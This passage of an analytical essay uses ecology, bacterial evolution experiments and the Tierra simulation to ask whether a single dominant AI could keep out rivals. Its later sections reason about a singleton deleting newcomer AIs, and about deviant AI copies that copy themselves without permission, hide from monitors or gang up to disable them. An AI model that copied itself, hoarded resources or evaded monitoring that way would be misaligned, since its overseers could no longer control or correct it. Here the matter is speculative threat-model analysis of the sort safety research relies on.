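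Around generation 6,500, one population nevertheless split into two lineages, L and S, named after their large and small colonies. L grows faster on glucose. S survives better after the glucose runs out and feeds on acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism, so L helped create S's niche. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that the two coexisted for more than 14,000 generations and that no third strain replaced both of them.

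In *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced the DNA of all 12 populations every 500 generations. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that sequencing over time has shown that nine of the 12 evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. Both lineages kept adapting, and new mutations spread through one without displacing the other.

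However, the diversity was limited and took a long time to appear. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that new lineages took an average of about 16,000 generations to emerge in Lenski's populations, and that none formed in a separate well-mixed experiment of about 3,000 generations. Coexistence can also end. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) followed 42 mutations through 20,000 generations of another population, where two lineages coexisted for a long time but not permanently.

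*Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* (Ascensao, Denk and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens after one of the two lineages disappears. The researchers grew S from generation 6,500 without L in 12 cultures. Within about 60 generations, two of the cultures contained a new type with large colonies. When rare, some clones of this type could invade a population of S alone or L alone, but the new type could not invade a mixture of L and S near their usual proportions. Removing L had therefore allowed a type to spread that L and S together would have kept out.

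Unlike L, which has the advantage while the glucose lasts, the new type had its clearest advantage over the original S after the glucose ran out. S clones from generations 17,000 and 40,000 produced no noticeable new type in 48 cultures over the same period, but in a richer medium it appeared within three days in nearly all cultures of S, whatever generation the S came from.

Even single mutations can make fitness depend on frequency. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) put five mutations that had helped the early bacteria in Lenski's experiment into the ancestral strain, singly and in pairs. They then competed strains against each other, with one starting at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. Fitness depended on frequency in about 80% of the pairs of strains, and in most cases a strain did worse as it became more common.

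Much of the effect arises because the mixture uses up its glucose sooner when the faster-growing strain is common, which gives that strain less time each day to extend its lead. This shrinks the advantage but cannot turn it into a disadvantage, so it only delays exclusion, typically by hundreds of generations. For stable coexistence, a strain must gain when rare and lose when common. Ascensao and Abedi's team found this in at least two of the pairs, where some other interaction must have caused it. Strains therefore very often do better when rare, even in a flask with one sugar, but this advantage is much less often large enough to preserve both types.

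### Diversity without separate niches

Closely related strains of bacteria often live together in such numbers that it is hard to imagine a separate niche for each. Mahadevan, Pearce and Fisher, in *Spatiotemporal ecological chaos enables gradual evolutionary diversification without niches or tradeoffs*, a paper in the journal eLife, constructed a model in which none of the strains has one. On each of many islands, strain $i$ makes up a share $\nu_i$ of the population and, apart from migration, grows at the rate

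$$\frac{1}{\nu_i}\frac{d\nu_i}{dt} = s_i + \sum_j V_{ij}\nu_j - \Upsilon$$

The term $s_i$ is strain $i$'s general fitness, which helps it against every other strain, and $V_{ij}$ is the effect of strain $j$ on strain $i$. Subtracting the population average, $\Upsilon$, keeps the shares adding up to 1.

The model's main assumption is that if strain A does unusually well against strain B, B tends to do unusually badly against A. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them often interact this way. When a strain becomes common, the strains that do well against it multiply and drive it down, until they become common and are driven down in turn. On a single island, these swings grow larger until most strains die out.

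A low rate of migration between the islands keeps many of these strains from going extinct. A strain booms at different times on different islands, so when it is collapsing on one, migrants arrive from another where it is thriving. Strains that would fail the growth-when-rare test on an isolated island can therefore persist across the whole set.

Mahadevan and colleagues then introduced new strains one at a time. If the community started out diverse enough, the number of coexisting strains rose steadily, apparently without limit. If it started with only a modest number of strains, its diversity tended to collapse and was very unlikely to recover. A world that began with one dominant AI would start with less diversity than the steady rise requires.

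Diversity also depended on how much the strains differed in general fitness. If the probability of fitter strains fell faster than exponentially as fitness increased, the number of strains still rose, but more and more slowly. If it fell more slowly than exponentially, strains with very large general advantages kept arriving and diversity crashed. The model is therefore weak evidence that rivals would return under a singleton whose intelligence gave it a large advantage at nearly everything.

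Dividing a population among islands does not always help different types coexist, either. *CMU Research Challenges Long-Held Ecological Belief of How Rare Species Survive* (Williams, 2026) describes models by Anush Devadhasan and Oana Carja at Carnegie Mellon University. In populations that could not easily mix, types that had an advantage when rare coexisted for less time than types that were always equally fit. Data on birds in Japan's Ryukyu Islands were consistent with the models. Being rare was an advantage on individual islands but not necessarily across the whole island group.

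### Langley's "Singleton Attractor"

A 2026 model by a student named Langley leads to the opposite conclusion from the eLife paper: one agent ends up dominating all the others. Langley presented an early version under the name ninjahawk, in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, and later wrote the work up as a preprint, "Singleton Attractor". An agent's capability $S$ grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta(S)}$$

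and its share of the resources is

$$\frac{R_i}{R_{\max}} = \frac{S_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j S_j^{\alpha}}$$

More capable agents get more resources and so grow faster. The function $\beta$ represents how hard further improvement is. It is positive at first, meaning diminishing returns, and becomes negative once capability passes a threshold.

The sign of $\beta$ largely determines the result. To see this, leave out resources, hold $\beta$ constant, and compare two agents that start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1:

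| Value of β | What happens to the leader's 10% advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | It shrinks to 0.2% after 100 units of time |
| 0 | It stays at 10% |
| −0.3 | It becomes infinite after 3.24 units of time |

These agents do not compete or otherwise affect each other. When $\beta$ is negative, capability in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, and the agent that starts ahead gets there first. The follower gets there only about 0.09 units of time later.

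Langley varied how much the agents' resources overlapped in the model. After 15 units of time, the average ratio between the agents' capabilities was about 265,000 with complete overlap and still 1,103 with none. Langley concluded that separate niches do not protect weaker agents, and that several agents can remain comparable in capability only if some of them can never reach the threshold.

The simulation shows that agents in separate niches can become unequal. But exclusion in ecology means that the weaker type disappears, and in the simulation without overlap the weaker agent still has all its own resources. Calling the stronger agent a singleton requires the further assumption that it takes over its neighbour's niche. An agent 1,103 times as capable as its neighbour might well be able to do so, but Langley's equations contain no attack or conquest.

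Langley also tested random shocks. In the early version, one agent became dominant in every trial, although when the shocks were strong, which agent won was almost random. The preprint corrected the claim that a singleton always forms under such shocks.

The simulations with late arrivals are the most relevant to whether dominance could last. When the leader crosses the threshold, a newcomer needs about three times the leader's original capability to displace it. After 3.2 more units of time, it needs over a million times as much. But this gap keeps widening only because the growth equation doesn't limit the leader's growth. Real computers have limited energy and matter, so returns must eventually diminish, and then latecomers with enough resources could narrow the gap. Over a billion years, the leader's early growth would matter less than whether it had used its lead to stop others from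 catching up.

Mahadevan and colleagues' eLife model and Langley's model are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both allow for agents that are better at everything, and in both, a large enough general advantage destroys diversity. They differ in that a type that becomes common attracts strains that exploit it in Mahadevan and colleagues' model, but gains more resources and grows faster in Langley's. Neither model can show which would happen to a dominant AI, because each assumes one of these outcomes.

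### Removing newcomers while they are rare

In all these models and experiments, a newcomer fails only if it grows too slowly. Wrinkly spreaders, for example, do not seek out and kill mutants. A singleton could do something like this, and so exclude a newcomer without outgrowing it.

The growth-when-rare test can include deliberate removal. If the singleton finds and deletes a fraction $d$ of the newcomers per unit of time, they can establish themselves only if

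$$r_2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_{21}K_1}{K_2}\right) > d$$

In the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.5, newcomers with a maximum growth rate of 10% a year grow by 3.75% a year when rare. Left alone, they would reach 400 and could persist in their niche indefinitely. If the singleton removes more than 3.75% of them a year, they die out. Acting early also takes less work, since deleting ten programs is easier than deleting 400.

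A hostile program that copies itself quickly is harder to exclude. If it doubles every hour, the singleton must remove at least half of its copies every hour to keep their number from rising. A newcomer might also hide, or have defences that make it hard to remove even after the singleton has found it.

Fukami and colleagues' experiment shows how easily rare types go undetected. In vials where the early wrinkly spreader seemed to have stopped diversification, ordinary tests found no new wrinkly types. The researchers then repeated the experiment with bacteria engineered so that any mutation to the wrinkly form also switched on resistance to an antibiotic. When they applied the antibiotic, surviving wrinkly mutants appeared in every population, at frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Nine of the ten mutants they tested could invade a population of the ancestor from about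 that frequency. A singleton could build similar markers into its own copies, but an AI built by outsiders would not carry them.

Removal also leaves the niche empty. When Ascensao and Denk's team took L away, the remaining bacteria produced another type that could exploit its absence, and variety returned to the broth as soon as the shaking stopped. A singleton that relied on removal would have to keep searching for new competitors as long as such niches existed, unless it could fill them itself.

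## Whether one general intelligence could fill every niche

A single dominant AI that filled every niche would leave newcomers nothing to live on. No organism has ever filled every niche, partly because energy spent on one trait is unavailable for another, so the same organism can't be the best at living as both a tree and a shark. In September 2026, Beren Millidge set out an argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI might escape this limit.

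### Why strong selection can leave many types

Millidge starts from a simple model in which every type of agent has a fixed score. If π is a type's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and S(π) is its score, selection leaves the types in the proportions

$$p(\pi) = \frac{1}{Z} e^{\beta S(\pi)}$$

where β is the strength of selection and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose one policy scores 1 and another 0.99. The better one ends up about 1.1 times as common if β is 10, and about 22,000 times as common if β is 1,000. As β grows without limit, only the best policy survives.

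Even then, policies can differ in ways that do not affect their scores. If selection also tolerates a small loss ε, a trait can vary over a range roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\lambda}$, where λ measures how sharply the score falls as the trait moves away from its best value. A trait with a λ 100 times smaller can vary ten times as widely. Goals could be among these nearly neutral traits, since two AIs that are equally good at acquiring resources might want to use them for different things.

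The fitness of real organisms often depends on how common each type is, rather than being a fixed score. Selection can then lead to a stable mixture of types, and Millidge argues that stronger selection restores this mixture faster after a disturbance. This holds only up to a point, because very strong selection can overshoot the balance from one generation to the next. Millidge also accepts that some populations cycle or fluctuate chaotically instead of settling. Either way, strong competition alone does not imply that one type will win.

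This protection fails if some trait raises fitness whatever the other types do. If $f$ is fitness and $a$ and $b$ are two levels of the trait, the condition is

$$f(a, \ldots) > f(b, \ldots) \quad \text{whenever } a > b$$

with everything else that affects fitness held the same. In rock-paper-scissors, no hand is best against all the others, so each can do well when the hand it beats is common. But a player who could see the opponent's hand before choosing would beat all three, and would do no worse than draw against another player with the same ability. Players like this would take over.

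Intelligence might be a trait of this kind. People cannot outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin, but they can build cars, submarines and guns. However, people have not replaced earthworms or bacteria, and many bacteria live off people, so the example is not decisive. Still, a singleton only needs to be able to overrule every other type, not replace it.

### What intelligence costs

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns one point, a loss takes one away, and one player gives up $c$ points per round to see the opponent's hand before choosing. Against an equal mixture of the three hands, the seeing player averages $1 - c$ points, while the others average zero against one another, so seeing is worthwhile only if $c$ is less than 1. If everyone else plays rock, a player who always chooses paper earns a full point per round, which is more than the seeing player earns. The paper player loses this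 advantage when seeing players become common, because they beat paper every round.

Millidge's argument therefore requires extra intelligence to be worth the resources it uses over a very wide range. Otherwise, beyond some level, more intelligence reduces fitness. For example, suppose each doubling of the computing power an AI uses on a task adds $10 of value, and each unit of computing power costs $1. Going from 8 to 16 units adds $10 of value and costs $8, but going from 16 to 32 adds the same $10 and costs $16. An AI that always used 32 units would be more intelligent at this task but worse off than one that used 16.

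Some evidence suggests that AI training has diminishing returns. Millidge notes that each further reduction in a model's prediction error requires roughly doubling the resources. But a small reduction in error may make a model much more capable, so this does not show when extra intelligence stops being worth the resources. A singleton could also save resources by using its most intelligent systems only where the benefits justified it.

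### Strategy-stealing

A more intelligent AI would also have to be able to do whatever a less intelligent one could. Millidge calls this strategy-stealing, a term from game theory. In some symmetrical games, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it.

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), applied the idea to competition between people and unaligned AIs, which have goals their makers did not intend. The assumption is that "for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future", a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can use it for whatever they turn out to want.

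In Millidge's version, the more intelligent agent can use every strategy of the less intelligent one, and others that the less intelligent one can't. This changes the prediction for a singleton. If everyone can copy everyone else, as in Christiano's version, a rival that starts with 1% of the world's resources should be able to keep about 1%. Only Millidge's version implies that the most intelligent agent will gain on all the others.

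The cryptographer Wei Dai objected to Christiano that people may be unable to copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand. This supports Millidge's argument while the singleton is the most intelligent agent, because its rivals cannot copy its best strategies. But if the singleton stopped learning and outsiders built something more intelligent, the singleton would be unable to copy the newcomer's best strategies.

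Strategy-stealing can also fail if intelligence is uneven. Millidge points out that a person with an IQ of 145 is not better at every intellectual task than a person with an IQ of 130. AIs may be more uniform because the same architecture can learn almost anything. An AI might also be able to create a slightly less intelligent subagent with any skill it needed. Reed (2026) is more doubtful that AI easily becomes good at everything, and argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. If so, an AI could be far ahead at designing AIs and still have rivals in other fields.

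### Position and incumbency

Some strategies work only for an agent in a particular position. In Millidge's example, a president can order a lake renamed, but nobody will obey someone else who copies the order. Copying the president's route to office may not work either, because the next election will take place under different conditions. An agent that holds power or resources may therefore keep them for some time against a more intelligent challenger.

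This objection to Millidge's argument is a reason to expect a singleton to last longer, because the singleton would be the incumbent. It would already control the mines, power stations and data centres, and a more intelligent newcomer might never get to use them. The situation would resemble the Lotka–Volterra case in which whichever type arrives first keeps the other out. If intelligence did overcome every other advantage, however, a singleton would be safe only while nobody built anything more intelligent.

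Weaker agents can also combine against a stronger one. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where players form alliances against a leader who could defeat any one of them. Such coalitions are a serious obstacle to forming a singleton, but they threaten an established one less, because several independent agents would have to survive long enough to find each other and cooperate.

### The internalization gap

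Millidge expects that, if all these premises held, a singleton would create specialists for every niche rather than a mass of identical AIs, much as a body contains neurons, liver cells and immune cells. These specialists would not own resources, choose their own goals or control their own updates. Many would not be whole minds, since a singleton could load only the skill a task required, just as a programmer can call a library function without packaging a whole computer with it.

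Millidge's internalization gap concerns the benefits of independent minds that one mind cannot reproduce with such subagents. One way to write it is

$$G = V_{\text{independent}} - V_{\text{internal}}$$

where the first term is the value that a group of independent minds would produce, and the second is the most that a single mind could produce with the same resources. If G is zero or less, independence has no advantage. If G is positive, a singleton gives something up by not having independent minds around, but it does not follow that they will reappear. A singleton without competitors could simply accept the loss.

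Research is a plausible source of such a gap, because it benefits from disagreement. Suppose ten teams each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If all ten think alike and choose the same approach, the chance is 20%.

A singleton could get most of this benefit by ordering its teams to try different approaches. The engineer Eric Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a similar arrangement, in which several AI models propose competing plans and criticize one another's, and people choose among the results. A singleton would find it harder to reproduce the independent researcher who spends decades on an idea that everyone in authority considers worthless. Millidge suggests it might let some subagents explore on their own for long periods before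 reabsorbing them. It could also hand out part of its research budget by lottery.

The singleton would still decide how much freedom to allow, and it might give the least to research that questioned its goals or its right to rule. In science, these limits might mostly delay discoveries. Millidge thinks that if Einstein had not discovered relativity, someone else would have found essentially the same theory within a decade or two. A singleton that expected to last a million years could tolerate many such delays.

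### Markets and the case for central control

Markets seem to need independent agents because useful knowledge is scattered among many people. A mine manager may know that a pump is about to fail, and a central planner cannot easily collect every such fact. Prices let people respond to a shortage without knowing its cause.

Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that one AI could run an economy more efficiently than many separate owners. Large companies already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more products. They stop growing partly because coordinating people becomes disproportionately expensive. Any two people may have conflicting interests, and the number of pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. If all the workers were copies of one artificial general intelligence with the same goals, most of the costs of conflict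 would disappear.

Monopoly pricing is one of Dai's examples. Suppose a part costs a monopolist 2 to make, and three buyers value it at 10, 7 and 4. If everyone must pay the same price, the monopolist earns the most by charging 7. The third buyer then goes without, although that buyer values the part at more than it costs to make. The monopolist cannot solve this by asking the buyers what the part is worth to them, because they would all give a low number. Copies with a common goal would have no reason to lie, so the third one would get the part.

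The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that complexity is a problem as well as conflicting interests. In Shah's experience of large companies, the company's plan was too big and complex for any employee to understand easily, and perfect loyalty would not change that. Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that each division could operate like a separate company, while a chief executive looked for the rare cases in which coordinating them would help. The divisions of a singleton could also trade with each other at efficient internal prices.

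Shah then pointed out that such divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so the company would lose the information it gets from seeing which firms succeed. Dai suggested giving each division its own accounts and closing those that lost more than they contributed. Shah had imagined each division as the only one in its field, so the company would have nothing to replace a division it closed. A singleton could run several divisions in each field, though this would duplicate some work. But if it rewarded them for good results, it would again favour subagents that were skilled at making their results look good.

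Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the larger problem. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that agents with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets on theoretical grounds, and he called this a warning about his own prediction.

The gap between a central planner and independent minds that trade depends mainly on how well AIs can share what they know. Millidge expects them to communicate far more efficiently than people do, perhaps by exchanging internal states directly instead of words. That would help a central planner, but it would also make trade between independent minds easier, so it does not clearly favour either arrangement.

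### Specialists and the case for many services

A specialist may survive because it is cheaper than a generalist. In the 2023 essay *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Millidge suggested using a small model first for narrow tasks and a large one only when the small one fails. Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per request and handles 90% of requests, and the large one costs 20 cents. Sending 100 requests to the large model costs $20, while trying the small model first costs $3, provided the system can detect when the small model has failed.

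An independent specialist could therefore undercut an AI that used its largest model for everything. But a singleton could build or copy that specialist, and the internalization gap would then be close to zero. The short essay *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?* gives energy efficiency and adaptation to local materials as reasons to expect many specialized agents. These are good reasons to build different machines for different jobs, but the machines could all have the same owner.

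Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case for many specialized systems. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, separate systems translate, design, plan and do other tasks, and some develop new services as people need them. No single system has to do everything, because the collection as a whole can. Agents are one kind of product among others. Drexler writes that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value", since diverse services call for diverse capabilities and separate systems can compete with and check one another.

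Dai disagrees because services built for different tasks would have different aims, which would bring back the losses from conflict. He expects a single self-modifying agent to improve faster than a collection of services with the same resources. Shah thinks the main argument for services is that they may be easier to build, which Dai's objection does not address.

Whether one general intelligence could fill every niche may not matter much for a singleton's future, because separate services that one authority can shut down are only variety within the singleton.

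### What recent models show

Millidge's view of specialization has changed since 2023. In an essay that year, Millidge argued that cost would soon slow the growth of large general models. GPT-4 had cost at least $100 million to train, and Millidge expected one of its successors to cost more than $1 billion. As growth slowed, Millidge predicted, AIs would split into types adapted to different economic niches. Most would be customized versions of large models, because tasks in unrestricted settings need a kind of common sense that small models lack.

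In September 2026 Millidge wrote that the last few years had "pretty convincingly falsified" the earlier claim that specialization would become more important. General systems had become more dominant as they became more intelligent. If this continues indefinitely, Millidge sees few intrinsic barriers to a singleton.

By contrast, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* reports that systems with many components have become dominant over the same period, and that people now organize AI work as structured workflows. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers build current agents by connecting a language model, trained mainly to predict text, to separate software that runs its tools. This design makes it easier to add tools and supervise the agent, but the connection can become a bottleneck.

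One general model can be the core of thousands of agents with different tools, instructions and permissions, so general models can succeed even while the agents built on them differ. The success of general models is evidence for strategy-stealing, since one system now does many jobs that people once expected to need separate ones. It is weaker evidence about the distant future, because it covers only a few years, and it does not show that intelligence can overcome an incumbent's control of resources.

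### One kind of model or one agent

One kind of model could also dominate without any single agent dominating. *AGIs as collectives* points out that even if developers train only one artificial general intelligence, they will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. Those copies could work for one authority or for several at war with each other.

| | One authority can overrule all the others | Several authorities cannot overrule each other |
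|---|---|---|
| One kind of model | A singleton that runs copies of one program | Rival states that run copies of the same program |
| Many kinds of model | A singleton with thousands of specialist designs | Rival states that each have their own designs |

We cannot tell which case applies just by counting agents. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes Moltbook, a site where tens of thousands of AI agents interacted, as the first agent ecology to combine such scale with the messiness of the real world. That number is not enough to work out how many kinds of model the agents used or who could switch them off.

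A singleton's survival depends on the columns of the table, but the evidence for general models concerns the rows. Dai's argument about economies of scale concerns the columns, but it does not show that a single authority would emerge. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI to outcompete the rest. If several countries did this with AIs of similar ability, there would be several very large agents. Millidge prefers the word "supermind" to "singleton" for a similar reason, since a few superminds could each contain a vast number of subordinate minds and still compete with one another.

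An established singleton would gain more from filling every niche, because outsiders would find few unused resources and have little to offer that it could not make itself. But its own specialists would run the mines, power stations and data centres, so they would already hold positions that an outsider would struggle to reach.

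## Rivals that arise from the singleton's own parts

The specialists that run a singleton's mines, power stations and data centres could become rivals if they began to copy themselves, or to keep resources for their own ends, and the central authority could not stop them. Biologists have studied similar conflicts among the cells of animals, which descend from cells that lived and reproduced alone. According to *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022), multicellular groups have evolved at least 25 separate times, but in most of them each cell can still reproduce by itself. Cells lost that ability in only a few lineages, including animals, plants and fungi.

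### How cells became parts of a body

Most cells in an animal's body die with it and leave no descendants. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how selection can favour such a sacrifice. Hamilton's rule is that a helpful trait spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and $r$ is their relatedness. In a family, $r$ is the probability that the two inherited the same copy of a gene, which is one half for full siblings. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more, $rb$ is 1.5 and the trait spreads. For a half-sibling, $rb$ is only 0.75 and it does not. Between clones $r$ is 1, so any sacrifice that produces more offspring than it costs can spread.

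*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on evolving robots. The rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve, even though the robots' genes changed one another's effects, which the simplest versions of the theory exclude.

A body that grows from a single cell starts as a clone, so its cells have no evolutionary conflict of interest. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) explains that conflict becomes possible as the body grows, because more cell divisions produce more mutations. Some of these mutations make a cell divide when it should not.

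Starting each generation from one cell limits the damage from selfish mutant cells. If one of them founds a new body, every cell in that body has the mutation and there are no cooperative cells to exploit, so the body competes poorly with others. Animals that reproduce by splitting or budding can pass on thousands of cells at once, so a selfish lineage can be passed on with cooperative ones. A singleton opening a new data centre could likewise start from one approved program, or it could send a mixed group of experienced copies, along with any faults they had acquired.

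Many animals also separate the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, from the rest of the body early in development. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does this after four rounds of cell division. When researchers removed the germline's precursors from an eight-cell embryo, the worm developed normally but its gonads contained no eggs or sperm. A mutation in a muscle cell therefore cannot pass to the next generation. An AI could imitate this by denying its working copies access to the machinery that makes new copies.

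These safeguards are less common than one might expect. Howe and colleagues note that sponges and *Hydra* keep cells that can become either germline or body cells throughout life. Some strains of flatworm have reproduced in laboratories for decades only by splitting, apparently without ill effects. Even a separate germline doesn't give complete protection. Some mutations make sperm-producing stem cells divide faster, so the mutant cells become more common as a man ages, and the same mutations cause developmental disorders in children who inherit them.

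### What relatedness means for copies of an AI

Two exact copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1 in the family sense, but they won't necessarily cooperate, because Hamilton's rule predicts which traits spread under selection, not what a designed agent will do. Identical copies still compete if each wants resources for itself. If their goal is instead to keep a power grid running, each copy should accept deletion whenever that helps the grid, and so should an unrelated program with the same goal. Evolution produced cooperative cells largely through shared genes, but a designer could give copies a shared goal directly.

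Relatedness matters again if a copy's goal changes and the copy can reproduce. It then depends on whether others share the changed trait, and Howe and colleagues note that a new mutation has a relatedness of zero to the rest of its group. Selection could therefore favour a deviant copy exploiting its neighbours even if the rest of its program were identical to theirs. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that relatedness in the general form of Hamilton's rule need not come from kinship, so programs with different origins could also be closely related with respect to obedience.

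Similarity also has to be measured against the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

$$R = \frac{Q - \bar{Q}}{1 - \bar{Q}}$$

where $Q$ is the probability that the helper and the recipient share the relevant gene, and $\bar{Q}$ is the same probability for two random members of the population. Suppose neighbouring copies share a trait 99% of the time. If random copies share it 90% of the time, $R$ is 0.9 and selection can favour considerable sacrifices between neighbours. If random copies also share it 99% of the time, $R$ is zero. Near-perfect uniformity therefore does not protect cooperation once variants start to compete. With complete uniformity the formula divides zero by zero, because there is no variation for selection to act on.

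### Policing and its limits

Policing is how a whole suppresses parts that reproduce or act at its expense. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males. Other workers quickly remove most of these eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes two explanations for this behavior. Workers may be more closely related to the queen's sons than to one another's sons, or the colony may lose too much when workers lay eggs instead of working.

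The second explanation, colony efficiency, seems to matter a good deal. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) concludes that workers police to make the colony more efficient, not purely because of relatedness. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers in small new colonies leave worker-laid eggs alone, while those in large colonies destroy them. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that relatedness stays the same as the colony grows, so it cannot explain the change.

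This is encouraging for a singleton, because its monitors would not need any family interest in stopping a deviant. But Howe and colleagues think enforcement alone is unlikely to suppress conflict completely. The monitors would also be copies or subsystems of the singleton, so they could deviate too. Honeybees partly avoid this problem because many workers police one another, so a single disloyal worker cannot stop the policing.

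Cancer shows what happens when policing fails. A tumour's cells compete, and those that grow faster or hide better become more common. But cancers rarely evolve anything very complex, because conditions inside a tumour keep changing and the lineage normally dies with its host. The next cancer has to start again, while the body's defences have improved over millions of years because animals with poor defences left fewer offspring.

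Transmissible tumours are the exception. Dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams have cancers whose cells move from one animal to another, so selection can continue after the first host has died. Some of these cancers have evolved ways to avoid the host's defences.

I think a singleton would be worse placed than an ordinary animal to control rivals among its own parts. An animal's cancers usually die with it, but a singleton would not die of old age, and its deviant lineages could spread between data centres as a transmissible cancer spreads between dogs. Animals' defences have also been shaped by natural selection, whereas a singleton would have to design its own well without belonging to a population in which the badly policed members died out. It could, however, test its defences on small groups of copies and inspect a suspect program far more closely than an immune system can inspect a cell.

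### The chance that a deviant lineage survives

Suppose one copy begins to reproduce without permission. Each member of its lineage copies itself at a rate $b$ (no longer the benefit in Hamilton's rule), and the singleton removes each member at a rate $d$. The earlier test for removing newcomers compared average growth with removal, but a lineage that starts from one copy can also die out by chance.

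Let $q$ be the probability that the lineage eventually dies out. The first event is a removal with probability $d/(b+d)$ and a copying with probability $b/(b+d)$. After a copying there are two lineages, and both die out with probability $q^2$. Therefore

$$q = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,q^2$$

The solutions are $q = 1$ and $q = d/b$. If $d$ is at least $b$, the lineage is certain to die out. If $d$ is smaller than $b$, it survives with probability

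$$1 - \frac{d}{b}$$

A deviant that copies itself once a day on average has a 50% chance of surviving if the removal rate is 0.5 a day, and a 1% chance if the rate is 0.99. It never survives if the rate is 1 or more.

A lineage that is certain to die out can still do harm first. With one copying and two removals a day, it has about a 0.1% chance of ever reaching ten members at once. With only 1.1 removals a day, the chance is about 6%. Reaching ten could be decisive if ten deviants together could disable the monitors, because the removal rate would then fall.

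Small chances also add up. If $k$ deviant lineages arise independently, at least one survives with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^k$$

When each has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one survives is 63% after 100 deviations and over 99% after 500.

Removing deviants faster than they can copy themselves prevents this only if it works against every kind of deviant. Suppose one deviation occurs each day, and the singleton removes almost all of them faster than they can copy themselves, but one in a million hides well enough to copy itself twice as fast as the singleton can remove it. Such a deviant appears about every 2,700 years, and its lineage survives half the time. A lineage would therefore become established about every 5,500 years, or about 180 times in a million years.

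The singleton could reduce this number by making deviations rarer or by studying each failed one. Resets would also help if they reached the deviants. The singleton would still have time to respond after a lineage became established, since survival in this model means only that the lineage escapes early extinction. But the two rates are unlikely to stay constant as the lineage grows, because its members may become faster to copy or harder to remove.

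### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs could change in this way. It had room for 60,000 instructions (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Ray put in one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processing time, and a procedure called the reaper removed programs when the memory was nearly full.

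Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. One kind arose from a single-bit mutation. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with a short pattern, and the mutation changed this into the pattern that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and made offspring without the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could find and run the copying routine in a neighbouring program.

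Some hosts evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Then hyper-parasites appeared, which took over a parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite. They drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of close relatives. This population evolved programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Finally, cheaters of 27 instructions appeared between these cooperators and captured their processors.

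Parasites also preserved diversity. Ray turned mutation off and started a population with 20 sizes of host program. Only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When Ray repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Several features of Tierra made this possible:

- Programs could not overwrite one another, but any program could read and run another's code.
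- Programs found code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address, so a search could end in a neighbour's code.
- Tierra deliberately flipped bits and occasionally carried out instructions incorrectly.
- The reaper kept freeing space for new programs.
- The language had only 32 instructions, which made it more likely that a mutated program would still work.

Ray chose this language because ordinary machine code is so brittle that almost any random change breaks a program. A singleton could instead use brittle code, check every copy, and prevent programs from running one another's instructions. But its copies would need to share information to be useful, and language models can follow instructions they find in ordinary text. Preventing that would be harder than removing Tierra's bit flips.

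Accurate copying might also no longer be enough once parasites exist. Ray found that evolution could continue without random bit flips or faulty instructions, because some parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs. A singleton would have to remove such programs as well as prevent errors.

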